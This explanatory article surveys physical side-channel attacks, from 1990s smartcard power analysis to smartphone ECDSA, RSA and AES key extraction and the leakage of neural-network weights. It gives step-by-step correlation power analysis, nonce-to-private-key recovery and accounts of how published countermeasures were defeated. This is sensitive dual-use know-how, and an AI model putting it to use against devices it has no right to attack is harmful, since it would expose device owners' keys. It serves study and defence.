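# Physical side-channel attacks, from smartcards to smartphones and cloud-hosted neural networks

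## How did side-channel attacks read keys from smartcards?

A physical side-channel attack recovers secret data from a computing device by measuring a side channel, which is a physical effect of the device's work, such as the time a calculation takes, the power the chip draws or the electromagnetic waves it gives off. These attacks do not target the mathematics of a cipher, and most do not damage the chip. In the 1990s researchers used them to read secret keys from smartcards, the plastic cards with an embedded chip that banks, telephone companies and television broadcasters issue to their customers. Researchers have since used the same methods on smartphones, graphics processors and the chips that run neural networks, where the secret can be the network itself.

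### Why power draw depends on data

A digital chip consists of transistors, microscopic switches that combine into logic gates. In CMOS, the technology of nearly all modern chips, a gate draws most of its current when it switches. The gate's output wire acts as a small capacitor, which charges or discharges when the output changes between 0 and 1. This movement of charge consumes power and produces an electromagnetic field around the chip. The number of wires that switch in each clock cycle depends on the data being processed, so the power draw and the field do too.

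Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan (1999), in *Investigations of Power Analysis Attacks on Smartcards*, measured the effect on ordinary cards with 8-bit processors. While a byte travelled from memory to a register, each additional bit that changed on the card's internal wiring raised the voltage pulse by about 6.5 millivolts. They averaged 500 recordings to see this clearly, because the noise in a single recording had a standard deviation of 7.5 millivolts, slightly more than the effect of one bit.

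To exploit the effect, an attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the signal from the data. Most of the literature uses one of two simple rules. The first is based on the Hamming weight of a value, which is the number of ones in it, so 1011 has Hamming weight 3. The second is based on the Hamming distance between two values, which is the number of positions in which they differ, so 1011 and 0010 have Hamming distance 2. Some chips reset their internal wires to a fixed state before each transfer, and the signal then follows the Hamming weight of the new value. On others, the old value is still on the wires when the new one arrives, and the signal follows the Hamming distance between them.

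### The smartcard as a target

A contact smartcard has no battery. The reader supplies its power and clock signal through metal contacts, so an attacker who builds a reader controls both. The attacker only needs to put a small resistor in the ground line (Messerges and his co-authors used one of 16 ohms) and record the voltage across it with a digital oscilloscope. The recording of one operation is called a trace. At five million samples a second, a one-millisecond operation gives a trace of 5,000 points.

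Smartcards of the 1990s ran at around 4 MHz. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999), in *Differential Power Analysis*, noted that equipment sampling at 20 MHz cost less than $400. That rate gave an attacker about five samples per clock cycle. The card's processor handled one byte at a time and ran nothing else at the same time, so little unrelated activity obscured the signal.

Who holds the card matters as much as its electronics. A bank or a broadcaster puts a key on a card partly so that the cardholder can't copy it, so the person with a motive to extract the key may be the one holding the card. That person can run the card thousands of times in private, on inputs they choose, and the attack leaves no mark. Messerges and colleagues distinguished weaker attackers, who can observe only a single encryption, from stronger ones with unlimited access, the strongest of whom also know the card's hardware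 and software in detail. Most of the classic results assume unlimited access.

### The first public attacks

Governments knew of the problem before academics did. The United States had spent heavily on TEMPEST, a classified programme to stop electronic equipment from giving away secrets through its emissions. Public research began with timing attacks. Paul Kocher (1995), a cryptographer, reported in a mailing-list post headed *Announce* that an attacker could find secret keys by timing how long a device took to process messages. The full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, followed in 1996.

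RSA, a widely used public-key cipher, decrypts a message by raising it to a secret exponent and keeping the remainder after division by a public number. A simple implementation goes through the exponent's bits in turn, performing a squaring for every bit and an extra multiplication only where the bit is 1. An attacker who knows the first few bits can calculate everything the device did up to that point, and so how long the next multiplication would take for each message. The attacker subtracts this time from the measured total for many messages. The remaining times vary less than before if the device performed the multiplication, and more if it did not. The attacker uses this difference to guess the bit, then reuses the same timings for the next one. Kocher tried the method on a common software library with 250 timings per trial, and it identified the right guess in about 88% of comparisons.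 After a wrong guess, no later guess fits the timings, so the attacker can go back and correct the mistake.

The same scheme, in which the attacker guesses a small part of the secret and tests the guess statistically, also worked with measurements of power consumption. In June 1998 Kocher (1998) announced that his firm, Cryptography Research, had tried power analysis on a large number of smartcards and found all of them vulnerable. By the time the paper appeared the next year, the firm had extracted keys from almost 50 products, including some that were not smartcards.

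Attacks using electromagnetic emissions appeared in 2001. Quisquater and Samyde (2001), in *ElectroMagnetic Analysis (EMA)*, measured the field that a smartcard processor radiates and got results at least as good as those from its power supply. Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, in *The EM Side–Channel(s)*, then found that a chip emits several distinct signals carrying somewhat different information. Attackers could use some of these signals to defeat protections against power analysis. They could also measure emissions from devices whose power line was out of reach, which became important when attacks moved beyond smartcards.

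### Simple power analysis

The most direct way to use a trace is simple power analysis, in which the attacker reads the sequence of operations from the shape of one or a few traces. The traces that Kocher and colleagues published in 1999 show a card running DES, the American encryption standard of the time, with its 16 rounds of scrambling visible as 16 repetitions of one pattern. At higher magnification, the traces also show whether the processor took a particular jump in its program, because the two cases diverge at one clock cycle. If that jump depends on a key bit, the attacker can read the bit from the trace.

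*Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) describes a device running RSA on which a multiplication draws more power than a squaring, so it shows up as a taller bump in a recording of the device's power use. A short bump followed by a tall one means a 1 in the secret exponent, and a short bump alone means a 0. For example, the sequence short, tall, short, short, tall means 101. An attacker can read the whole key from a single recording this way.

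Partial readings also help an attacker. Messerges and colleagues calculated that learning only the Hamming weight of each of the eight bytes of a DES key cuts the search from 2<sup>56</sup> keys to about 2<sup>45</sup> or 2<sup>38</sup>, depending on whether the card uses the key's parity bits.

Programmers can remove most such leaks by writing code that performs the same steps whatever the key is. Simple power analysis also needs differences large enough to stand out from the noise, and the effect of a single data bit is usually too small.

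### Differential power analysis

Averaging many traces reveals small effects. The 2011 tutorial illustrates this with 4,000 traces from a smartcard running AES, the cipher that replaced DES. At one early stage, AES looks up each byte in a fixed substitution table. The experimenters knew the key, so they could sort the traces by the last bit of the first table output. The power reading at that moment averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, on the oscilloscope's scale of 0 to 255. Individual readings varied around these averages with standard deviations of about 10, so a single trace reveals almost nothing about the bit, but 4,000 traces are enough to establish that the groups differ.

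An attacker who doesn't know the key can't be sure of sorting the traces correctly, so differential power analysis uses the sorting to test guesses. The attacker guesses a small part of the key, calculates what the bit would have been in each trace, splits the traces into two groups by that bit and subtracts one group's average from the other's. If the guess is right, the difference spikes at the moments when the chip handled the bit, but if it is wrong, the split is close to random and the difference shrinks towards zero in proportion to one over the square root of the number of traces. Kocher and colleagues obtained clear spikes from a DES card with 1,000 traces, and reported that an automated refinement needed fewer than 15 on most smartcards.

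Their method predicts one bit and treats the rest of the byte as noise, which wastes information and can mislead. In 2004 Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, examined the "ghost peaks" that wrong guesses sometimes produce. For one output bit of one DES table, two key guesses predict the same value for 56 of the 64 possible inputs, so both produce a peak, and the false one is sometimes larger. Collecting more traces doesn't fix this, because the overlap comes from the table itself.

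### Correlation power analysis, step by step

The three authors, who worked for the smartcard maker Gemplus, proposed predicting the whole byte. Their leakage model says that the power $W$ rises in a straight line with the number of bits that flip:

$$W = a \cdot H(D \oplus R) + b$$

$D$ is the value the chip is handling, $R$ is the value previously on the wires, and $\oplus$ is the exclusive-or operation, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. $H$ counts the ones, $a$ is the power per flipped bit, and $b$ covers all other power consumption and noise. If the wires start at zero, the Hamming distance reduces to the Hamming weight of $D$. The attack on AES works as follows.

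1. Record a trace for each of many encryptions with known, varying inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_N$.
2. Choose one byte of the key and guess its value, $g$.
3. For every input, calculate the intermediate value that the chip would have produced if the guess were right. In AES this is $S(x_i \oplus g)$, where $S$ is the substitution table.
4. Convert each intermediate value into a predicted signal $h_i$ with the leakage model, for instance by counting its ones.
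5. Compare the predictions with the measured power $w_i$ at the same point in every trace, using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(w_i - \bar{w})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i - \bar{w})^2}}$$

6. Do this at every point of the trace and for all 256 guesses, and rank the guesses by their highest correlation.

The bars mark averages over all the traces. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 1 when high predictions go with high readings and low with low. Multiplying every reading by a constant, or adding one, leaves the coefficient unchanged, so an attacker can use it without knowing $a$ or the constant part of $b$.

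The attacker predicts the table output as the intermediate value because the substitution table scrambles its input, so even one wrong key bit changes the predictions irregularly. If the attacker predicted only $x_i \oplus g$, a guess with one wrong bit out of eight would still reach three quarters of the correct guess's correlation, making the two hard to tell apart.

Brier and colleagues calibrated their model on an unprotected 8-bit chip running DES, which takes in its key in eight six-bit pieces. With only 40 traces, the correct value ranked first for all eight. For the first piece, it had a correlation of 92%, against 74% for the runner-up. On a 32-bit chip whose tables and starting state they also knew, 100 traces were enough. The method depends on such knowledge of the chip. If the leakage model is badly wrong, correlation loses its advantage over the older one-bit method, which they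 conceded is still useful for hardware too unusual to model.

### A worked example

A cipher with 4-bit values is small enough to work through by hand. This example uses the table from PRESENT, a cipher designed for very cheap chips. The table replaces the numbers 0 to 15, in order, with 12, 5, 6, 11, 9, 0, 10, 13, 3, 14, 15, 8, 4, 7, 1 and 2.

Suppose a card combines the secret key 0011 with each input by exclusive-or, then looks up the result in a table. Its power reading is 50, plus 10 for each 1 bit in the table's output, plus some noise. The attacker knows the inputs and the readings and wants to compare two guesses for the key, 0011 and 0001.

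| Input | Reading | Output if key is 0011 | Ones | Output if key is 0001 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 56 | 0000 | 0 | 1101 | 3 |
| 1001 | 84 | 1111 | 4 | 0011 | 2 |
| 0000 | 83 | 1011 | 3 | 0101 | 2 |
| 1111 | 58 | 0100 | 1 | 0001 | 1 |
| 0011 | 69 | 1100 | 2 | 0110 | 2 |

In the top row, the input is 0110. Under the guess 0011, it becomes 0101, or 5, which the table replaces with 0. Under the guess 0001, it becomes 0111, or 7, which the table replaces with 13, or 1101 in binary.

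The readings average 70 and deviate from that average by −14, 14, 13, −12 and −1. The squares of these deviations add up to 706. The predicted counts average 2 under both guesses.

For the guess 0011 the counts deviate from their average by −2, 2, 1, −1 and 0, and the squares add up to 10. Multiplying these row by row with the deviations of the readings gives 28 + 28 + 13 + 12 + 0 = 81, so

$$r = \frac{81}{\sqrt{10 \times 706}} \approx 0.96$$

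For the guess 0001 the deviations are 1, 0, 0, −1 and 0, with squares adding up to 2. The products give −14 + 0 + 0 + 12 + 0 = −2, so

$$r = \frac{-2}{\sqrt{2 \times 706}} \approx -0.05$$

The right key scores clearly higher here, but five readings are too few to rely on, because the wrong guess 1010 would score 0.88 on the same data. With all sixteen inputs and no noise, the correlation for 1010 falls to 0.38, and no wrong guess gets above 0.5. Several wrong guesses have strongly negative correlations (0101 scores −0.93 on the five readings), and an attacker who knows that more ones mean more power can discard them.

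### Why the attacker can go byte by byte

AES most commonly uses a 128-bit key. Trying every key would take up to 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which no computer can do. With a good cipher, an attacker also can't tell when a guess is partly right, because decrypting with fifteen of the sixteen key bytes correct still produces gibberish.

The side channel removes that protection because it exposes values from the middle of the calculation. At the start of AES, the chip combines each input byte with one key byte and looks up the result in a table, before any mixing between bytes. Each table output therefore depends on a single key byte, which has 256 possible values. The attacker tests all 256 to find the byte, then moves on to the next. All sixteen bytes take 4,096 tests, and the same traces can be used for every byte. The leak is usable only briefly. In the smartcard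 traces of the 2011 tutorial, the spikes for one table output were gone by the second round, because the cipher had mixed its bits with many others. An attacker who sees only encrypted outputs can work backwards from the last round in the same way.

How long an attack takes depends mostly on noise. Kocher and colleagues attacked AES on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and recovered the full key in 125 seconds from 65,536 encryptions captured in one recording. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements, who needed fewer than ten traces. The difference is largely due to the noise in measurements of a real chip.

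### Learning from a copy

All the attacks so far start on the target device, with a leakage model that is little more than an informed assumption. An attacker with a second device of the same type can do better. Chari, Rao and Rohatgi (2003) pointed out that simple and differential power analysis both discard part of the information in each trace. Their alternative, the template attack, dates from 2002. Choudary (2015), in *Efficient multivariate statistical techniques for extracting secrets from electronic devices*, calls it a very powerful method.

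The attacker first runs a copy of the target, called the profiling device, many times with known keys and records its signal. From these recordings, the attacker builds a template for, say, each value of a key byte. The template describes the average signal at chosen moments and how the noise varies around it. The attacker then records the target and finds the template that makes the recording most probable. Because the long series of measurements is done on the copy, a few recordings of the target may be enough. The attack can therefore defeat a device that changes its key often or limits how many times it can be used.

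The method assumes that the copy and the target leak in the same way. This is a fair assumption for mass-produced cards, and it is common in later work too. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, lists access to an identical profiling device among the attacker's general capabilities.

### Testing whether a device leaks at all

A manufacturer has a different problem from an attacker. It wants to know whether a product leaks, and it can't try every attack that anyone might invent. In 2011 Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, all of them at Kocher's firm, put forward a standard test. In its usual form the tester records one group of traces in which the device processes the same fixed input every time, and another in which the inputs are random. If nothing in the signal depends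 on the data, the two groups should look the same. The tester compares them at every point in time with Welch's t-test, which for groups of equal size $n$ is

$$t = \frac{\bar{X} - \bar{Y}}{\sqrt{S_x^2/n + S_y^2/n}}$$

where $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ are the two averages and $S_x^2$ and $S_y^2$ the two variances. By convention a value beyond 4.5 in either direction counts as a leak. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, give the corresponding chance of a false alarm as about 6.8 in a million at any one point. It has to be that small because a trace has so many points: with the 5% level common in other sciences, a trace of 5,000 points from a perfectly silent chip would raise some 250 false alarms. As a further precaution, Jun and Rohatgi (2013) fail a device only if it crosses the line at the same moment in two independent sets of data.

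For the AES card described above, with its averages of 116.9 and 121.9, the formula gives a $t$ of about 15 for 2,000 traces in each group. With 170 traces in each group, $t$ would still reach 4.5.

A large $t$ shows that the signal depends on the data, but showing that someone can extract a key from it requires an attack. A small $t$ doesn't rule out a leak, since more traces might reveal one. The test also compares only averages, and as Mikulec and colleagues stress, two groups with equal averages can still differ in spread or shape. This is a concern for chips that use masking, a defence that splits each sensitive value into random parts.

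### What a neural network computes

These methods require a chip that repeatedly combines inputs the attacker knows with a fixed secret. Chips do this when they encrypt data, and also when they run a neural network.

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A popular choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a score for each kind of object that a picture might contain. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

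The multipliers are the weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the network does its task well, and they then stay fixed while the network is in use. The architecture is the number, types, sizes and order of the network's layers. Two networks with the same architecture can do quite different things because their weights differ.

A chip with one multiplier can't produce a weighted sum in a single step. It keeps a running total, the partial sum, and adds one product at a time. In the notation of Qaiss and colleagues, the total starts at $z_0 = 0$, and each step gives

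$$z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i x_i$$

with $x_i$ for the inputs, $w_i$ for the weights and $z_i$ for the partial sums. For the inputs 2, 3 and 1 and the weights 0.5, −1 and 4, the partial sums are 1, −2 and 2. Every one of them passes through a register, and the power needed to overwrite the old total with the new one depends on how many bits change. The opening partial sum depends on a single known input and a single secret weight, much as the first table output in AES depends on one input byte and one key byte, and so an attacker can try to recover weights by correlation as well.

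## How were the attacks made to work on smartphones?

A smartphone does much of the same cryptography as a smartcard, such as signing payments, proving its owner's identity and decrypting messages. Its main chip is a system on chip, which holds several processor cores, graphics circuits, memory controllers and often a neural network accelerator. As on any CMOS chip, the chip's power draw varies with the data it processes, but reading a key from its emissions is considerably harder than from a smartcard's.

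### What makes a phone harder than a smartcard

Clock speed is the most obvious obstacle. Phone processors run at one to three gigahertz, hundreds of times faster than the smartcards of the 1990s. *Nonce@Once* (2021), by Alam, Zajic and colleagues, used a radio receiver that cost about $800 and captured a 40 MHz band. On a 1.4 GHz phone, that gives one sample every 35 clock cycles, far too few to see single instructions.

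A phone's operating system also interrupts one program to run another, moves programs between cores, and raises or lowers the clock frequency with the workload. Differential and correlation power analysis compare the same step of a computation across many traces, and each of these changes shifts when that step appears in a trace. The other cores add signals unrelated to the secret.

Phone hardware also makes the attacks harder. Small transistors move less charge when they switch, so they give off a weaker signal. On the iPhone 4, Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues (2021), in *Let's Take it Offline*, had to work around a memory chip stacked on top of the processor, which kept their probe away from the circuits they wanted to measure. Power use was also hard to measure. A converter on the circuit board steps the battery's voltage down for the processor, and the charge it stores evens out the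 brief dips that an attacker looks for. Measuring on the battery's side would have shown only the converter's charging cycle.

The early attacks on phones got around the speed problem by targeting public-key cryptography. RSA and elliptic-curve ciphers calculate with numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long, which a processor must handle in pieces of 32 or 64 bits. Multiplying two such numbers takes many clock cycles, so even a slow receiver can follow the order of the multiplications.

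### Why a leaked nonce gives away the key

Many of these attacks target ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, which Bitcoin wallets and Apple Pay use. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding $k$ copies of a starting point $G$ gives the point $kG$. Calculating $kG$ is quick, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find $k$ from $kG$ on a large curve. The multiples of $G$ repeat after $n$ steps, so calculations with multipliers keep only the remainder after division by $n$.

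The signer's private key is a number $d$, and the matching public key is the point $dG$. To sign a message, the signer condenses it into a number $z$ with a public hash function and picks a random number $k$, the nonce, which has to be secret and new for every signature. The signer then calculates $kG$, takes the horizontal coordinate of that point as $r$, and works out

$$s = k^{-1}(z + r \cdot d) \bmod n$$

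The signature consists of $r$ and $s$. Anyone can see these two numbers and calculate $z$, but the equation still has two unknowns, $k$ and $d$. If the nonce leaks, only $d$ remains. Multiplying both sides by $k$, subtracting $z$ and dividing by $r$ gives

$$d = \frac{s \cdot k - z}{r} \bmod n$$

For example, let $n = 23$, $r = 7$, $z = 4$ and $s = 5$, and suppose a side channel has revealed the nonce, $k = 5$. Then $s \cdot k$ is 25, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Subtracting 4 gives −2, which is 21 modulo 23, and dividing by 7 gives the private key, $d = 3$. As a check, $z + r \cdot d$ is 4 + 21 = 25, and dividing by the nonce gives 5, the value of $s$ in the signature.

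One fully known nonce is therefore enough to forge signatures for as long as the key remains valid. But the nonce changes with every signature, so an attacker can't average thousands of traces of the same secret, as they could on a smartcard. They have to recover nearly the whole nonce from one trace, or learn a little about each nonce from many signatures and combine that information. Combining it works because every signature is made with the same $d$. Each signature adds an equation with a partly known nonce, and with enough equations only one value of $d$ fits them all. Attackers find it with lattice methods, which turn the equations into a search for an unusually short vector in a grid with many dimensions.

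### A two-dollar probe and a sound card

The usual way to calculate $kG$ resembles RSA's method of raising a number to a secret power. The program starts from $G$ and goes through the bits of $k$ after the first, doubling the current point for each bit and then adding $G$ if the bit is 1. If the nonce $k$ is 5, or 101 in binary, the program doubles, doubles again and adds. An attacker who can tell doublings from additions can work out the nonce from their order.

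In *ECDSA Key Extraction from Mobile Devices via Nonintrusive Physical Side Channels*, Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues (2016) extracted ECDSA keys from phones without opening them. They held a $2 magnetic probe near the device, or measured power through an improvised adapter on its USB cable, and recorded the signal with a USB sound card. They needed a bandwidth of only a few hundred kilohertz, thousands of times below the processor's clock speed. Additions showed up as bursts of energy at certain frequencies, which the team separated from the noise with a filtering technique called singular spectrum analysis.

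OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, reduced the number of additions by rewriting the nonce in a form with fewer nonzero digits instead of processing it bit by bit. The order of doublings and additions therefore showed where the nonzero digits were, but not their values. Each trace was also noisy, and interrupts often cut into it. The attack therefore needed a few thousand signatures and a lattice calculation to combine them. It recovered complete keys from OpenSSL and from CoreBitcoin, a Bitcoin library, on iOS devices. The team showed only a partial leak from OpenSSL on Android and from Apple's CommonCrypto library.

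A probe this small fits under a tabletop or in a phone case, and a doctored charger could take the power measurements. The need for a few thousand signatures is a more serious limit, since most people don't sign that often. Genkin and colleagues pointed to Bitcoin micropayment channels, in which a phone signs a new transaction automatically for each small payment. OpenSSL's developers replied that "hardware side-channel attacks are not in OpenSSL's threat model" and planned no fix for the affected version. Apple's library in iOS 9 already contained protections, and the team found no evidence that it was vulnerable.

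### One decryption is enough

Library developers were by then moving to constant-time code, which executes the same instructions in the same order and reads the same memory locations whatever the key is. They mainly wanted to stop malicious software on the same processor from learning a key through timing and memory use. The change also removed the visible pattern of doublings and additions, although the values being processed still depended on the key.

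*One&Done* (Alam, Khan and colleagues, 2018) used this against OpenSSL's constant-time version of RSA, which processes the secret exponent in groups of five bits. For each group, it performs five squarings and then one multiplication by a number from a prepared table, so the order of operations reveals nothing about the exponent. OpenSSL can also multiply the message by a random value before decrypting it, which is called blinding and stops attackers from choosing messages that make the multiplications leak. The team ran its tests with blinding switched on.

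The attack examines the brief gaps between the long multiplications, when the program fetches the next bit of the exponent and appends it to the current group. This takes only a few instructions, and the useful part of the signal is 23 samples long. But those instructions handle the exponent rather than the message, so blinding doesn't change them, and a one-bit difference is large enough to recognise. The attacker finds each gap by looking for a sharp jump in signal level that occurs in every multiplication. Constant-time code makes this easier because the gap always follows the jump after the same delay.

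Alam and colleagues attacked two phones (a single-core 800 MHz Samsung Galaxy Centura and a four-core 1.1 GHz Alcatel Ideal) and a small Linux board. They first recorded 15 decryptions under known keys. They sorted the snippets of signal by the bit's value and its place in the group, clustered similar snippets, and averaged each cluster to make a reference. They then assigned each unknown snippet the bit value of the closest reference. Using one decryption for each of 135 random 2048-bit keys, they recovered at least 95.7% of the exponent bits on every device.

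The attack was less accurate on the phone with more cores. RSA decryption with a 2048-bit key uses two secret exponents of 1,024 bits each. On the Samsung, the attack misread at most four bits per exponent. On the Alcatel, activity on the three other cores made 13 to 16 bits unreadable in most runs, and the attack misread about as many again. Unreadable bits are less of a problem than misread ones, because the attacker knows where they are and can try both values. The two exponents must also satisfy equations involving the public key, and a search using these equations rebuilt the full key within a second in every case.

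The team recorded these traces with a laboratory spectrum analyser, but saw very similar signals with a receiver costing under $1,000. Its remedy was to have the program fetch tens of exponent bits at once, so that their effects overlap in a single snippet and the attack does no better than guessing. OpenSSL adopted this change in May 2018, before the paper appeared. The change also made the calculation slightly faster.

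### One signature is enough

Elliptic-curve libraries had their own constant-time method. In the Montgomery ladder, the program keeps two points and performs one doubling and one addition for every bit of the nonce. The bit decides only whether the two points trade places first. To hide even that, the program runs the same instructions whether it swaps them or not. It turns the bit into a mask of all ones (swap) or all zeros (don't swap), calculates

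$$\delta = (a \oplus b) \mathbin{\&} \text{mask}$$

and replaces $a$ with $a \oplus \delta$ and $b$ with $b \oplus \delta$. The & operation keeps a bit of $a \oplus b$ only where the mask has a one. Take $a = 1011$ and $b = 0110$, for which $a \oplus b = 1101$. With a mask of 1111, $\delta$ is 1101, so $a$ becomes 0110 and $b$ becomes 1011, and three bits flip in each. With a mask of 0000, $\delta$ is 0000 and nothing flips.

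In terms of Hamming distance, a swap changes about half the bits of each value and a non-swap changes none. For a single machine word, the difference is too faint for a cheap receiver to detect on a gigahertz phone. But a point on the curve fills many words, and the program swaps either all of them or none, so about 80 consecutive writes leak the same information. Alam and colleagues showed in *Nonce@Once* that this repetition amplifies the leak until it is visible in one trace, so a technique that protects against software attacks made the physical attack easier.

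The attack was tested under fairly realistic conditions on the same Alcatel model and a ZTE ZFIVE from 2018. The phones stayed closed, with their shielding in place, Wi-Fi connected and Android at its factory settings. The probe worked up to about 20 millimetres from the case. The phone gave no signal to mark the start of the calculation, so the attack searched a continuous recording for the repeating pattern of doublings and additions. Ten or fewer recordings with known nonces were enough for training.

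The team attacked four libraries on the two phones and a development board, 100 times for each combination, and recovered the secret all 1,200 times. Interrupts and bursts of activity on other cores hid some bits, so the attacker had to try possible values for them. For each candidate nonce, the attacker can use the formula for $d$ to compute a candidate private key and check that key against the public key. The worst case was the Libgcrypt library on the ZTE phone, which typically required about 2,000 candidates and never more than 65,536.

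As a defence, the team proposed combining $\delta$ with a random word, so that the number of ones no longer depends on the nonce. This made signing less than 0.1% slower. The first version had no effect because the random word cancelled out, so the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, removed it. The team had to add an instruction that made the compiler treat the word as something that might change between uses.

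### Attacks on the AES hardware in iPhones

AES is a much harder target on a phone. A phone encrypts a block in a tiny fraction of the time it needs for a signature, often in a dedicated circuit, so a slow receiver can't follow the computation. But the key stays the same, and a patient attacker can keep collecting traces.

Lisovets and colleagues attacked the AES circuit of the iPhone 4, released in 2010. Apple gives each phone its own 256-bit key, which software can use but not read. To check a passcode, the phone mixes it with this key in a calculation that takes about 80 milliseconds. An attacker who doesn't have the key therefore has to guess passcodes on the phone itself. Even with the limit on attempts disabled, trying all six-digit codes takes 22 hours, and all eight-digit codes 92 days. Extracting the key lets the attacker move the guessing to faster computers.

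The researchers avoided most of the phone's complexity by never starting its operating system. A known flaw in the iPhone 4's first start-up program, which Apple can't repair in phones it has already sold, let them run their own code with only one task active. This code fed random data to the AES circuit and signalled the start of each operation through the volume-down button's contact. The traces still didn't line up, so the researchers shifted them until their peaks matched and discarded about a fifth of them. To deal with the stacked memory, they tried a probe at 625 positions and found the strongest signal near the edge of the package.

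Lisovets and colleagues used the correlation power analysis that researchers had developed for smartcards. They didn't know the circuit's design, so they guessed that it completed one round of AES per clock cycle and tested different leakage models with a key they had chosen. The best model was the Hamming distance between the results of two successive rounds. With it, some key bytes took 30 million traces and others up to 270 million, whereas Kocher's firm had needed fewer than 15 traces for most smartcards. Lisovets and colleagues couldn't say whether the circuit contained a countermeasure or the signal was very weak. Collecting 500 million traces took two weeks and analyzing them took another, after which two graphics cards could search all eight-digit passcodes in under three hours. For six-digit passcodes, guessing on the phone would have been quicker than the attack.

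Haas, in *Electromagnetic Side Channel Attacks on Apple CoreCrypto*, reports better figures for the iPhone 7 of 2016. The attack targeted the AES implementation in Apple's main cryptographic library, which uses special processor instructions, and needed 5 to 30 million traces. The phone can encrypt the necessary data, less than half a gigabyte, in under two seconds. However, that time excludes the attacker's measurement and analysis, and the experiment relied on custom software on the phone.

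### The Fairphone 4

In *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025), Oberhansl, Schink and colleagues found no published physical side-channel attack on cryptographic keys in a phone released after 2018. Researchers had measured newer models, including the iPhone 14 Pro, but only to learn what the user was doing. The team, from the Fraunhofer research institute AISEC and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, set out to repeat the *Nonce@Once* attack on more recent hardware. They started with a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, and then moved to the Fairphone 4, whose chip is also used in mid-range phones from Samsung and Xiaomi.

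| Device | Released | Processor cores | Manufacturing process | Attacked cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4 | 2010 | 1 at 800 MHz | 45 nm | AES |
| Galaxy Centura | 2013 | 1 at 800 MHz | 45 nm | RSA |
| Alcatel Ideal | 2016 | 4 at 1.1 GHz | 28 nm | RSA, elliptic curves |
| iPhone 7 | 2016 | 2 at 2.34 GHz, 2 at 1.05 GHz | 14 nm | AES |
| ZTE ZFIVE | 2018 | 4 at 1.4 GHz | 28 nm | elliptic curves |
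| Raspberry Pi 4 | 2019 | 4 at 1.8 GHz | 28 nm | elliptic curves |
| Fairphone 4 | 2021 | 2 at 2.21 GHz, 6 at 1.8 GHz | 8 nm | elliptic curves |

On the Raspberry Pi, the older method of listening around the processor's clock frequency gave mostly noise. The team found a clearer signal at about 130 MHz, one fourteenth of the clock frequency, where bursts came in groups of 5, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 3 and 3. These groups exactly matched the multiplications in one step of OpenSSL's Montgomery ladder, which showed where each swap took place. When the team changed the clock frequency, the signal's frequency changed in proportion, so an attacker can find it at any clock speed. Its physical origin is still unclear.

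The swaps no longer looked different to the eye. The team trained a neural network on 800,000 recordings of single swaps, and it classified 98% of new ones correctly. OpenSSL's nonces have 521 bits on the curve the team chose, and from each of four single traces the team recovered most of them correctly (496, 508, 509 and 517 bits). Finding four wrong bits means trying about three billion combinations, which is practical, but to correct 25 an attacker needs to know which bits are doubtful.

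### A countermeasure that didn't hold

After *Nonce@Once*, Libgcrypt's developers changed their conditional swap to use both the mask and its inverse. The code now handles one word of all ones and one of all zeros whether or not it swaps, so the total number of ones is the same. But the chip handles the two masks at slightly different moments, and a fast enough oscilloscope can separate them. Writing the results to memory also still flips about half the bits after a swap and none otherwise.

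Oberhansl and colleagues' network classified swaps in the protected library with the same 98% accuracy. In four complete traces, the attack recovered 207, 210, 226 and 235 of 255 nonce bits, fewer than expected at that accuracy. Even in the best trace, 20 bits were wrong, and an attacker who didn't know which ones would have to search about 2<sup>98</sup> combinations. The network gives a probability for each guess, which narrows the search, and Oberhansl and colleagues consider an attack from a single trace still feasible with more computing. They do not report recovering a key. The countermeasure made the attack harder but did not remove the leak.

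They also tested the random word that the 2021 team had proposed. That team could not distinguish swaps from non-swaps with its $800 receiver. Using a laboratory oscilloscope, a better probe position and a million traces, the later team found a strong difference with Welch's t-test, but it reports no attack on this version. OpenSSL's developers discussed a countermeasure but never adopted one.

### From Linux to Android

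For the first test on the Fairphone, the team kept the software as simple as it could by replacing Android with a plain version of Linux and tying the calculation to one of the six smaller cores. It also milled off the plastic over the chip to bring the probe closer. Collecting two million training examples took less than a day, and the network reached 99.8% accuracy. In two test traces, it got 505 and 517 of 521 bits right. This suggests that the 8-nanometre chip was not a major obstacle once the probe was on the bare silicon.

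Frequency scaling even helped the attack, because the phone saves energy by speeding up its cores only under heavier load, and computing one signature is a light load. In about nine out of ten traces, the smaller cores ran at 768 MHz and the larger ones at 787 MHz, slower than the processor in the Alcatel phone of 2016. When the team forced a larger core to run at its maximum of 2.21 GHz, it still found usable signals at lower frequencies.

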